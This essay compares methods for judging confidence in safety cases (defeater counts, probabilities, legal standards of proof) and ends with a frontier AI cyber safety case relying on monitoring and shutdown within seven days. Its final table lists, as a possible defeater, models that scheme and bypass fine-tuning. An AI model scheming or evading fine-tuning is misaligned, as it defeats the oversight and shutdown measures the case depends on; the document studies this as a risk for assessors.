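| Witness | Veracity (6 questions) | Objectivity (4 questions) | Sensitivity (5 questions) | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Clara | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Schum took the number of open questions to show how much the listener is taking for granted. In a 1991 paper, he combined the three grades into one expression by adding up the numerators and the denominators, then adding 3 to each total as a benefit of the doubt. For Anna, this gives 14 out of 18. But in both that paper and a later book, he insisted that Baconian grades "cannot be meaningfully combined in any algebraic way".

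Graydon suggests a reading that removes the contradiction, in which the grades remain three separate ranks and the running total only illustrates why a higher rank means that the listener knows more. On this reading, Anna's testimony has at least as much support as Ben's, because she ranks no lower than he does at any step. Anna and Clara cannot be ranked against each other, because Anna did better on veracity and Clara on objectivity, and the grades do not show which matters more. Adding up the open questions would instead treat their testimony as equally supported.

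### How a rank became a count

Cohen's grades depend on three conditions that Graydon finds missing from eliminative argumentation: the tests belong to a particular class of hypotheses, they come in order of importance, and each includes the ones before it. Goodenough and colleagues instead list whatever defeaters apply to a claim and count the ones they have eliminated.

The difference matters when doubts are unequal. Graydon imagines a safety case that relies on software test results. One defeater is that the tests used the wrong version of the software. Another is that random memory errors in the word processor corrupted the test report. Engineers would score 1|2 whether they removed only the doubt about the version or only the doubt about the word processor.

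The count can also put two arguments in the wrong order. Suppose engineers agree on a list of five doubts about test evidence, starting with the most serious, and use it to judge two test reports:

| Doubt | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| The tests used the wrong version | Removed | Open |
| The tests did not resemble real use | Removed | Removed |
| The oracle missed failures | Removed | Removed |
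| The record of which code ran is mistaken | Open | Removed |
| Memory errors corrupted the report | Open | Removed |
| Count of doubts removed | 3 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Rank, by the last doubt removed without a gap | 3 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |

Report B has the higher count, but its tests may have been run on a different program. The rank therefore gives report B no credit until someone settles the first doubt.

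However, the rank depends heavily on the order of the list. If the engineers reversed it, report A would rank 0 and report B would rank 4. Graydon says that the order need not be perfect and that ordering mainly saves effort. This is right for experiments in which every test includes the earlier ones, but less reassuring for defeaters that engineers remove separately and in any order. He acknowledges that there may not always be an empirical basis for deciding which of two defeaters is more important.

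An assessor can sometimes compare two arguments without ranking the doubts by seriousness. If two teams work from the same list of doubts, and one has removed every doubt the other has and at least one more, that team's argument has better support. Neither report in the table meets that condition, so the assessor has to judge for herself how serious the open doubts are.

Counting also hides a neglected subclaim, much as an average does. Goodenough and colleagues combine the scores of subclaims by pooling their defeaters, leaving out duplicates, and adding any defeaters that apply only to the parent claim. Suppose a case has 20 subclaims, each with five defeaters that no other subclaim shares, and the engineers have eliminated all the defeaters for 19 subclaims but none for the last. Leaving aside doubts about the inference to the parent claim, the pooled score is 95|100. Under Cohen's rule,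 the parent claim would have a grade of zero if the subclaims were comparable.

### One remaining doubt, written as 1|2 or 3|4

Goodenough and colleagues themselves found that the score depends on how an engineer describes a doubt. Their single test of the four-block program gave a score of 3|4 for the doubts about gross errors. The program has only two paths from start to finish, and the test followed one of them. An engineer who listed one doubt for each path would score the same test result 1|2, although one source of doubt remains either way.

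They conclude that nobody should compare such scores directly or treat 3|4 as a sign of a more rigorous argument. The probability that the program has no gross errors is 0.999 under both descriptions. Methods that combine figures for many subclaims can give a different result when a hazard or subclaim is split, as the earlier examples showed.

The problem grows when somebody uses the counts in further calculations. In 2016, Duan and colleagues proposed turning them into a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that statisticians often use to represent belief about a proportion. They set its two parameters, α and β, to the number of doubts eliminated and the number remaining. They measured uncertainty by the distance between the two points where the curve changes from bending one way to bending the other:

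uncertainty = (2 / (α + β − 2)) × √((α − 1)(β − 1) / (α + β − 3))

A score of 6|10 gives α = 6 and β = 4, and an uncertainty of about 0.37. If an engineer splits each of the ten doubts in two without learning anything new, the score becomes 12|20 and the uncertainty falls to about 0.24. Duan and colleagues treat 8 out of 10 as stronger than 4 out of 5 because it shows that people have found and removed more doubts. That is reasonable if the extra doubts came from a wider search, but the formula gives the same result if they came from splitting the same doubts more finely.

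### Two replies to the problem of unequal doubts

In 2012, Goodenough and colleagues wrote that the number "really should account for relative defeater likelihood or importance" and promised a report on how to do this. By the following year they had decided it was unnecessary. In a workshop paper that Graydon quotes, they acknowledge that the defeaters in a set are unlikely to be equally important and that eliminating either of two unequal ones gives the same result, 1|2. But they argue that developers would not pad a safety case with trivial defeaters, just as they would not list extremely unlikely and harmless hazards to make a system look safer.

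This would exclude the word processor's memory errors, but the remaining doubts could still differ widely in seriousness, just as the hazards on an engineer's list of serious hazards do. The reply also assumes that the danger comes from developers who want to mislead, but Graydon points out that two honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of defeaters. The choice between paths and blocks is an example.

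Their better reply is that readers should focus on the remaining doubts. In the program example, this removes the conflict between 1|2 and 3|4.

Counting the remaining doubts instead of reading them reintroduces the same difficulty. An engineer could split the open doubt about atypical keypad users into doubts about their age, training and eyesight, which would raise the number of open doubts from two to four.

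Goodenough and colleagues' cautions indicate that they never meant the score to be used alone. But an assessor who follows their advice bases her decision on the list of doubts, and the score adds little.

### Graydon's recommendations

Graydon asks researchers to stop calling the count Baconian probability, so that nobody assumes it has the properties of Cohen's ranks. He also wants anyone who writes about it to say that its validity has not been established empirically. Defeaters might usually be close enough in importance for the errors not to matter, but in 2016 he knew of no evidence for this.

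He does not rule out a use for the count. Its supporters would need to name a benefit, show that using the count brings it, and show that it outweighs the harm done when a weaker argument gets a higher score. One possible benefit is tracking progress within a single project. If engineers only eliminate doubts from a fixed list, a rise from 9|20 to 14|20 means they have eliminated five more, and nobody has to compare different lists.

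He also sees a limited role for true ranks. If engineers agreed on an ordered list of defeaters for a common type of inference, such as the step from test results to a claim about software, they could rank two arguments of that type. They could not give a whole safety case a rank to compare with a pass mark, because a safety case contains many types of inference and each would have its own list.

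Graydon is more favourable to a method that he, Hawkins and others proposed in 2011. It attaches a separate confidence argument to each important step of the safety argument. The confidence argument must show that there are good grounds for the step, that the people making it have looked for gaps in their knowledge, and that the gaps they found are acceptable. A gap can be acceptable because evidence against the step is unlikely to exist, or because the step hardly depends on the missing knowledge. The method follows Bacon in searching for kinds of exception, and it produces no score.

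### The weight of evidence

A list of open questions contains information that a single probability leaves out. Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), gave a chapter to the "weight of arguments", which concerns how complete the relevant evidence is rather than which way it points. Schum used "weight" for the number of tests performed compared with the number possible.

Suppose two assessors each put the probability that a pump is safe at 90%. One has answers to 18 of the 20 questions she considers relevant, while the other has answers to three and relies mainly on the record of similar pumps. The second assessor has much more to learn, and what she learns could change her estimate a lot. If the missing answers are easy to get, she has a good reason to wait for them before approving the pump.

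The probabilistic method can represent some of this if an assessor reports more than one figure. For example, the width of Bloomfield and colleagues' curve shows how unsure the assessor is of the pfd. But the curve does not show which questions are open, so it is less useful for deciding what to investigate next.

Goodenough and colleagues suggest that i|n can be read as the amount of information available for removing doubts. That works poorly as a measure of weight, because i counts only favourable answers. An investigation that confirms a defeater adds information but does not change i. A score of 4|6 could therefore mean that two doubts are still open, or that engineers investigated both and found that the device is defective. Until the makers repair the device or narrow the claim, a reader needs to know which doubts are confirmed and which are still open.

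A weakness of the total n in eliminative argumentation is that the people making the safety case write the list of doubts. In Cohen's method, the list of relevant variables belongs to a whole field of research, and he held that a full grade in any field means resistance to every relevant variable on its list. A team that thought of three doubts and removed them all scores 3|3, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence. A team that searched for months, found 20 doubts and removed 17 scores 17|20. The second team may well have the more complete evidence, and an assessor can find out only by asking how each team searched.

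## The theory of legal proof that each method resembles

Courts also must decide how much evidence is enough, and legal scholars have long disagreed about whether a verdict depends on a probability. Some define proof as a probability above a threshold, which closely matches quantified confidence. Cohen's theory, in which proof grows as people exclude reasons for doubt, is closer to eliminative argumentation. A third group holds that judges and juries compare the two sides' explanations, which is not quite how either engineering method works.

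### A probability above a threshold

In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan used decision theory to work out when a jury should convict. Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, C the cost of convicting an innocent person, and A the cost of acquitting a guilty one. If the jury convicts, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − P) × C. If it acquits, the expected cost is P × A. The jury should therefore convict only if

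(1 − P) × C < P × A

which is the same as

P > C / (C + A)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives two examples. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 0.9. In a civil case, where mistakes against either side might be equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. This matches the usual reading of the civil standard of proof, "preponderance of the evidence", as "more likely than not".

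An approver can use the same rule. Approving an unsafe system is like convicting an innocent person, and refusing a safe system is like acquitting a guilty one. If wrongly approving is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing, she should approve only when the probability that the system is safe is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Confidence of 95% is enough only if wrongly approving is less than 19 times as bad.

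Quantified confidence supplies the P in this rule. The rule gives a reason for choosing one pass mark over another, which Graydon and Holloway found missing from most numerical methods. The approver still has to judge how much worse one mistake is than the other, and no test of the system can settle that because it is a judgement about values.

The rule needs her best estimate of the probability, but many of the figures in the probabilistic tradition are deliberately cautious limits. With testing and static analysis, for example, multiplying by the sideclaim's probability gave 89.5%, while a fuller calculation gave about 99%. If wrongly approving is 19 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the threshold for approval is 95%, so she would refuse on the first figure and approve on the second. That threshold already makes her cautious, and using a cautious probability adds further caution, which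 she may want but should add knowingly.

A threshold also limits the share of approved systems that she should expect to be unsafe. If her probabilities are accurate and she approves a system only when its probability of being safe is above 0.999, that share is at most one in 1,000. The number of safe systems she refuses depends on how the probabilities are spread across the systems she sees.

Legal probabilism is a minority view among legal scholars. Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that jurors who worked with precise figures would come to see their role as largely mechanical. One reply is that the threshold can vary with the stakes, so someone still has to think about each case. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, notes that most courts have refused to let prosecutors put a number on "reasonable doubt". Pardo and Allen (2008), in *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*,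 cite a survey, reported in a 1978 judgment, in which American trial judges attached different probabilities to the same standards of proof.

### Cohen's contest between two cases

In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) argued that standards of proof make no sense as ordinary probabilities. He objected to the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1. Under that rule, one side's case in a lawsuit can be stronger only if the other side's is weaker. This excludes a comparison lawyers sometimes make between two similar lawsuits, that the plaintiff's case is better in one of them while the defendant's is equally good in both.

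Cohen preferred to think of a trial as a contest of strength between two separate cases. In his account, a case grows stronger as evidence rules out ways it could fail, and both sides' cases can be weak at the same time. He quotes a Massachusetts judge who wanted evidence that produced actual belief. The judge said in 1940 that a court could not find that an unidentified new car was coloured merely because more coloured cars than black ones were made that year.

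Eliminative argumentation resembles Cohen's theory because the case for safety begins with no support and gains it as engineers remove specific doubts. The resemblance is weaker when engineers count those doubts, since Cohen refused to treat all tests as equally important. In a passage that Graydon quotes, Cohen suggests that whether birds are mating is perhaps more relevant to hypotheses about their plumage than temperature is.

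Eliminative argumentation also lacks a second, opposing case. In Cohen's account of a civil trial, the defendant's case has its own strength, which the court compares with the plaintiff's. In a confidence map, unresolved defeaters count only as gaps in the case for safety, so three open doubts that point to the same dangerous fault look the same as three unrelated ones.

This matters because Cohen relied on the contest to make the outcome fair. He accepted that a litigant might lose because his side had not made the strongest case it could, and he blamed the litigant, his lawyers or his witnesses for that. A patient who will depend on an insulin pump has no lawyer at the assessment. If nobody thinks of the defeater that matters, she bears the consequences without having had a chance to raise it.

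In one respect engineers are closer to Cohen's ideal than courts are, because they can repeat a test under different conditions, for example by running a pump again at a different temperature. Schum pointed out that a witness reports a single event, so nobody can vary the circumstances systematically as a scientist would.

### Comparing rival explanations

Pardo and Allen think judges and jurors look for the account of events that best explains the evidence, as people do in science and everyday life. Their theory, called relative plausibility, describes a simpler process than either of the other two theories does.

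The parties first offer competing accounts of what happened, and jurors may add their own. The jurors then choose between them. Other things being equal, an account is better if it is consistent and simple, explains more facts and more types of fact, fits what people already believe, and avoids assumptions made only to save it. No formula combines these qualities. Psychologists who studied jurors, notably Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, found that they build stories from the evidence and choose between them in much this way.

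How good an explanation is depends on the alternatives. Suppose the owner of a necklace finds it in her maid's pocket. If everybody agrees that someone stole it, "the maid stole it" is a good explanation. But if the maid says it was a gift, its presence in her pocket no longer favours theft, because a gift would explain it equally well.

In a civil case, the party with the better explanation wins. If the explanations are equally good or bad, or there is too little evidence to choose between them, the party with the burden of proof loses. In a criminal case, jurors should acquit if any sufficiently plausible explanation is consistent with innocence. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that jurors who do this are no longer inferring the best explanation, since they may acquit someone whose guilt explains the evidence best. Pardo and Allen agree, but reply that the criminal standard is meant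 to favour the defendant.

Allen and Pardo (2019), in *Relative plausibility and its critics*, describe their field's move towards explanation as very similar to a paradigm shift in science, though on a smaller scale. Ho (2019), in *How plausible is the relative plausibility theory of proof?*, questions whether legal proof is comparative at all. Nance (2019), in *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, calls the theory an important contribution but finds it incomplete as a description of what courts do and further flawed as an interpretation of it. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, finds the description attractive but sees no conflict between it and probability. Allen and Pardo reply to these commentaries in *Clarifying relative plausibility*, where they restate their claim that relative plausibility is the best version of the explanatory approach.

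Gelbach's point matters most for safety cases because, if he is right, an assessor can compare explanations to reach a probability and does not have to choose between the two approaches.

### A case that the system is dangerous

Neither engineering method compares complete rival explanations. In the probabilistic method, a single figure for doubt covers every way the claim could be false, so an assessor who reads that there is 5% doubt about a pump does not learn what might be wrong with it.

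Eliminative argumentation comes closer. Many defeaters are small rival explanations of one piece of evidence. A system may have passed its tests because it works, or because the test oracle missed the failures. The logs of a user trial may contain no errors because the keypad is clear, or because the users were unusually skilled. But engineers settle these doubts one at a time, and nobody has to say whether one account of a dangerous system would explain all the evidence.

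To get such a comparison, a regulator could ask an independent team to argue that the system is dangerous. Suppose the maker of an insulin pump presents clean bench tests and a successful hospital trial. The team replies that the pump delivers too much when its battery is low. The bench tests ran on mains power, and the hospital's nurses changed the batteries every morning, so neither would have revealed the fault. This account explains both results, and the regulator can use it to decide what to test next. In a confidence map, the same worry might appear as two separate, vaguer doubts: that the bench tests were unrealistic and that the trial conditions were atypical.

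This differs from the negative argument that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, in which one author starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute it. Here, the people defending that claim want it to be upheld. They would need the same evidence as the developer, time to run their own tests, and pay that did not depend on the outcome.

The regulator would also need a standard for comparing the two cases. The developer wants permission and so has the burden of proof, like a plaintiff or a prosecutor. The three standards that Pardo and Allen discuss would then work as follows:

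| Legal standard | When the regulator would approve |
|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | The best explanation of the evidence is one in which the system is safe |
| Clear and convincing evidence | That explanation is clearly and convincingly more plausible than any in which the system is dangerous |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A safe system plausibly explains the evidence, and no dangerous one does |

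The bottom row is the natural choice for a system that could kill people. Under it, a developer with a poor explanation would not get approval even if the independent team's explanation was worse. Tuzet (2019) similarly argues in *Abduction, IBE and standards of proof* that the best explanation in a trial still has to meet the applicable standard.

But even the strictest row may be too lenient. If wrongly approving a system is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing it, Kaplan's rule forbids approval when there is a one in 500 chance that the system is dangerous. Most people would dismiss an explanation with a one in 500 chance of being true as implausible. Pardo and Allen accept that "plausible" is vague, but reply that percentages are no clearer because nobody can say whether 85% or 95% is beyond reasonable doubt. Kaplan's rule at least bases the percentage on how bad each error would be.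 A regulator comparing explanations would need some other way to account for unlikely but catastrophic dangers.

A weak independent team might fail to find a convincing danger only because it lacked time or imagination, yet the developer could present that failure as evidence of safety. An assessor would therefore need to be free, as jurors are, to construct explanations that neither side has offered.

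### Two elements at 0.7

A plaintiff usually has to prove several things, such as that the defendant drove carelessly and that the crash caused her injury. Suppose her evidence gives each of these two claims a probability of 0.7, and the claims are independent. Each probability is above 0.5, but the probability that both claims are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so she loses under the threshold rule. Yet common law courts seem to accept that a plaintiff who has proved each element has proved her case. Cohen raised this difficulty in 1977.

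The difficulty disappears under Cohen's own rules, because two comparable claims taken together get the lower of their two grades. Pardo and Allen respond that jurors accept one account of events as a whole, so if that account includes careless driving and an injury from the crash, it includes everything the plaintiff had to prove. Schwartz and Sober deny that this avoids the difficulty. Their objection is hard to dismiss, because an account with more parts has more ways of being wrong, however jurors choose it.

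Probabilists have several replies. Philip Dawid proposed measuring how strongly evidence supports a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. On this measure, independent testimonies together support the combined claim more strongly than any of them does alone. But Rafal Urbaniak showed that a combined claim can have a lower likelihood ratio than the separate claims in it. Other probabilists say the court should estimate the probability of the whole claim directly from all the evidence.

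Cheng gives up the threshold. He argues that the 0.5 rule follows only if the defendant's entire theory is that the plaintiff's theory is false. In a real trial, he says, jurors expect the defendant to offer an account of his own, and the plaintiff should win if hers is more probable than each alternative taken separately. With two elements at 0.7, the possibilities are:

- Both elements are true: 0.49.
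- Only the first is true: 0.21.
- Only the second is true: 0.21.
- Neither is true: 0.09.

The plaintiff's account is the most probable of the four, so she wins. Urbaniak objects that the three alternatives together have a probability of 0.51. Cheng answers that a court wants to settle on one account of what happened, and concluding that one of the three alternatives is true doesn't settle which.

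For a safety case, 0.49 is the right answer. If the probability that the maker has controlled each of two hazards is 0.7, and the two are independent, there is a 51% chance that at least one remains uncontrolled. That figure combines three possibilities: only the first hazard is uncontrolled, only the second is, or both are. Combining them makes sense here because the pump could harm a patient in any of the three. Urbaniak's objection therefore has much more force here than in court.

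Cheng's ratio would do badly as an approval rule. If a pump has ten independent hazards, each with a 0.7 probability of being controlled, the chance that the maker has controlled them all is under 3%, but every other combination of controlled and missed hazards is less likely. The most probable of these, in which the maker has missed one particular hazard, have a probability of about 1.2% each. An approver who compared the combinations one by one would therefore approve a pump that was almost certainly unsafe.

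Accounting for how bad each mistake would be reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Cheng's general rule multiplies each probability by the harm from the corresponding mistake, so an approver could require the safe combination to be 1,000 times as probable as any dangerous one. With two hazards, she would need a probability above 0.999 for each. But with 1,000 hazards that only just meet this requirement, the chance that the maker has controlled them all is about 37%.

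The puzzle also applies to Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted average, which gives 0.7 for the two hazards even though the chance that the maker has controlled both is 0.49.

### The gatecrasher

In Cohen's other puzzle, the organisers of a rodeo know that 499 people paid for admission, and they count 1,000 people in the seats. They issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid and who climbed over the fence. They sue one spectator, picked at random, for the admission money, and the probability that he did not pay is 0.501.

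The organisers should win under the threshold rule. They should also win against everyone else in the seats, and so collect 1,000 admission fees even though 499 people had already paid. Cohen thought this absurd. He wanted the court to consider how strong the organisers' case was against this particular spectator. They have no case against him, because nothing they know rules out that he paid.

Pardo and Allen's theory leads to the same verdict. "He climbed the fence" and "he paid at the gate" explain equally well why the man is in his seat. No evidence favours either explanation, so the organisers, who have the burden of proof, lose.

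Raising the threshold does not fix the probabilistic theory. In a variant by Charles Nesson, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody knows which prisoner took no part. Each prisoner has a 0.99 probability of guilt, but most people would refuse to convict any of them on that alone.

Some probabilists accept the result and reject the intuition, pointing out that courts convict on the word of eyewitnesses, who are often unreliable. Others try to explain the intuition. Cheng proposes that the court start by treating the two sides' accounts as equally probable, then compare how likely the evidence is under each. The numbers at the gate and in the seats would be the same whether or not this man paid, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the organisers lose. An eyewitness's testimony that he climbed the fence would change the ratio a great deal, because such testimony is much more likely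 if he did.

By the same reasoning, the organisers would lose even if 999 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid. Cheng admits that most people would let the organisers win if the share of non-payers were high enough, and that a court starting from even odds neglects base rates, meaning how common the thing in question was to begin with. Christian Dahlman disputes the ratio, arguing that it is well above 1 under plausible assumptions.

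Nance (2016) adds a separate requirement that a court should not find against anyone until it has the evidence that a conscientious investigation would produce. In his view, a high probability does not make up for a lack of weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty with applying this to the rodeo example, where the evidence is thin because of how the example is set up, not because of anyone's neglect. Other probabilists would lower the probability when evidence is missing, so that one number reflects both what the evidence shows and how complete it is. An assessor could then no longer tell whether a low figure came from bad results or from tests that nobody had run.

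### The good record of earlier systems

An argument from the record of earlier systems is the safety-case counterpart of the gatecrasher example. Suppose 1,999 of the last 2,000 pump designs were adequately safe, and a maker asks for approval of a new one based only on that record. The estimated probability that the new design is adequately safe is 0.9995. Under Kaplan's rule, with its threshold of about 0.999, the regulator could approve the pump even though nobody had examined it.

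On Cohen's theory, the maker has no case because he has not tested the new pump against anything that could show it to be dangerous. In eliminative argumentation, he has not eliminated any of the defeaters specific to that pump. If the regulator compares explanations, she finds nothing about the pump to explain, so she cannot choose between "it is like the others" and "it is the rare bad one".

The legal objection to such evidence is partly about fairness. It seems wrong to hold someone liable because of what the people around him did. A pump isn't owed that kind of fairness, and a regulator who ignored the record would lose useful information. She would want to know if half of the earlier designs had been dangerous, so she should include the record in her prior instead of starting from Cheng's even odds.

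Other parts of the puzzle do apply to safety cases. Unlike the spectator, who was picked at random, a new design is not a random draw from the old ones, and the danger may come from its new features. The regulator also has to decide which record counts. The new pump belongs to the class of all infusion pumps, the class of pumps from this maker, and perhaps the much smaller class of pumps that adjust their own dose, and each class may have a different record. Lawyers and philosophers call this the reference class problem and have no agreed solution.

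Another objection, from Dahlman, is that purely statistical verdicts give people no added reason to obey the law. The organisers' evidence would count against the spectator whether or not he had paid. Similarly, a maker who could win approval on the industry's record would have less reason to test his own pump. If other makers also tested less, the record would soon stop being a good guide.

Cheng's discussion of medical statistics suggests when the record should count for more. Courts that distrust bare statistics about a defendant still accept studies showing that people exposed to a chemical fall ill more often. He explains that the dispute in those cases is over whether the chemical causes the disease, and such results are much more likely if it does. A pump maker could argue the same way about a part that the new design shares with the old ones. A valve's success in 2,000 designs is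 good evidence about the valve if the new pump uses it under the same conditions, but it is very little evidence about new software.

Nance's requirement is easier to apply to a safety case than to the rodeo case, because someone can still test the pump, while nobody can now find out who climbed the fence. When there is little evidence about a new system, the developer has usually had a chance to collect more, and the regulator can reasonably refuse approval until the developer does so.

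### A court has to decide, but an approver can wait

A trial concerns a past event, such as whether the defendant drove through the red light, but an approver has to judge how a system will behave, perhaps for decades, in conditions that may change after she approves it. Even if a claim about a failure rate is correct, some risk remains. Kaplan's rule treats the defendant as either guilty or innocent, so an approver who borrows it first has to draw a line between "safe" and "unsafe".

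The court must also reach a verdict on the evidence it has. The burden of proof exists largely to settle who loses when that evidence leaves the matter open. An approver can instead ask the developer for more tests before deciding, an option that Kaplan's comparison of two decisions leaves out.

An invented example shows how much the option can be worth. Suppose that wrongly refusing a system causes a loss of 1, wrongly approving it causes a loss of 1,000, and the approver thinks it 99% likely to be safe. Approving now has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she should refuse if those are her only choices.

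Suppose a further test would catch 95% of unsafe systems and never fail a safe one. If she orders the test and approves only after a pass, the chance that she approves an unsafe system is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which gives an expected loss of 0.5. The test is worth ordering if its expense and delay together add a loss of less than 0.49, about half the loss from wrongly refusing a safe system. A probability helps her decide whether a test is worth ordering, and a list of open doubts helps her find one that would catch the fault she is worried about.

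Legal scholars distinguish punishing past acts from controlling future ones. Kaplow's *Burden of proof* separately analyses how much evidence to require when regulating future conduct. An approver can also grant permission in stages, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's aircraft example. She can limit a pump to one hospital, look at the results, and withdraw her approval if they are bad. Each of these steps reduces the harm a mistaken approval can do, so she needs less confidence before taking the next one.

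## Both methods applied to a frontier AI safety case

In 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much a decision-maker should trust a safety case for a frontier AI model. They also listed and ranked the defeaters, so their study applies parts of both methods to one argument. They started from the cyber template that Goemans and colleagues published in 2024, which is built on an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question.

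### An argument about cyberattacks

Two subclaims support the top claim that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The first is that, for known kinds of attack, the model would not make attackers more capable in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A developer can test this, for example by checking that the model scores no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of vulnerability tasks.

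The second subclaim is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. Developers can't test a model for kinds of attack nobody has thought of, so the template relies on watching for new attacks after release. Barrett and colleagues filled in this part with hypothetical claims that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that no such attack will do more than $1 billion of damage in that time.

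Three subclaims support the seven-day limit:

- Detection: incident monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Revision: the developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
- Removal: the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The sideclaim is that these steps follow one another without delay.

The argument for the damage limit is that no past novel attack cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after it was detected, so an AI-enabled one will not either. This has the weakness of any argument from the record of earlier systems, because attacks that use AI may be worse than past ones. It also leaves out any damage an attack did before it was detected. Barrett and colleagues also point out that this part of the case considers only financial harm, and they do not present the argument as a strong one.

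The seven-day limit has two defeaters. Novel attacks have sometimes gone undetected for many weeks, and managers may not follow the shutdown protocol when they are under pressure to keep the system online.

### From three steps to one figure

To show how the arithmetic works, Barrett and colleagues assumed a confidence for each piece of evidence and for its sideclaim. For removal, the evidence is a successful test of the shutdown protocol, and the sideclaim is that the test resembled real conditions.

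| Step | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Confidence in the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Removal | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The doubts about the three steps are 52%, 19% and 44%. They add up to more than 100%, so the sum of doubts gives zero confidence in the seven-day limit. The product of the three confidences is 21.8%. Barrett and colleagues also assumed 80% confidence that there would be no delay between steps, which lowers the product to about 17%.

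Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the example in 2025, leaving out the sideclaim about delays. They classed the three steps as cumulative and read the later figures as conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. On that reading, 21.8% is the exact probability that all three steps succeed on time, without assuming independence.

Conditional probabilities can also address one of Barrett and colleagues' own concerns, that the steps may share a budget, a team and research findings, so success in one makes success in another more likely. To account for this, whoever estimates the probability of each step must assume that the earlier steps have succeeded.

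The figure is exact for meeting all three deadlines, but the claim above them requires only that the whole process take no more than seven days. If detection takes two days, revision three and removal one, the developer misses the first deadline but still finishes in six days. The probability of meeting the seven-day limit is therefore at least as high as this figure, and could be a good deal higher if the developer often finishes the revision early. An engineer could get a better estimate by recording how long each step takes in drills and adding up the times.

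### The 99.3% requirement

Barrett and colleagues then asked how good the inputs would have to be for 95% confidence in the seven-day limit. The calculation has seven inputs: three for evidence, three for the sideclaims attached to that evidence, and one for the sideclaim about delays. If all seven are equal, the product rule requires

p⁷ = 0.95

p ≈ 0.9927

The sum of doubts requires 7p − 6 = 0.95, which gives 0.9929. Either way, each component needs about 99.3% confidence. Lower inputs give these results:

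| Confidence in each of the seven components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

The seven-day limit is a small part of the whole case. If a full case had 70 components that all had to hold, each would need about 99.93% confidence for the whole case to reach 95%. By Kaplan's rule, even 95% may be too low for a model that could do great harm.

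Bloomfield and Rushby's newer rules give higher figures for many arguments, but not for this one, since they agree that multiplication is correct for steps in a sequence. A developer could still strengthen a single step with diverse evidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest that monitoring could combine automated analysis of dark-web chat groups with threat reports that companies' security centres share. If each source alone justified 60% confidence and the two failed independently, together they would justify 84%, and confidence in the three steps would rise from 21.8% to about 30%. The benefit depends on how often one source detects an attack that the other misses, and a well-hidden attack might escape both.

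### Language models in place of experts

Someone has to assign probabilities to the claims at the bottom of the argument. Some of these claims are easy to judge, such as what a model scored, which follows directly from the test record. Others are forecasts, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable system within a day. For forecasts, Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. They had neither the time nor the access to recruit human experts, so they used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini instead.

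They set up 50 copies of the model and assigned each copy one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. Each copy read a description of the event and gave a probability. If the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise, every copy received the group's results and answered again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had varied less between rounds.

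Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The model's training data ended in October 2023, and the questions were all posted after December 1 of that year. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The forecasters had an advantage, because their final predictions could draw on six months or more of later news.

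The panel also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong. If the pattern is real, an assessor could treat disagreement as a warning, but the result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

The panel then estimated the chance that each of the template's eight defeaters was real. Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, and the results varied between runs by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

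| Defeater in the template | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Threat actors' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut systems down | 67% |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% |
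| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% |

If the eight doubts were independent, the chance that none was real would be about one in 3,700. They are surely not independent, and Barrett and colleagues expected developers to deal with most of them before relying on the case. The estimates still indicate that the template was far from finished.

The Metaculus test gives little reason to trust these eight figures. Metaculus questions have a date and a rule for deciding the answer, but "Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" has neither. It is also almost certainly true if read literally, so it is unclear what event has a 66% chance of happening. Even on questions with clear answers, a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing little. She could give 30% to every question and be well calibrated if 30% of the events happen, even though she cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones.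 The panel's answers were less extreme than the human ones, which may have helped its score without reflecting more knowledge.

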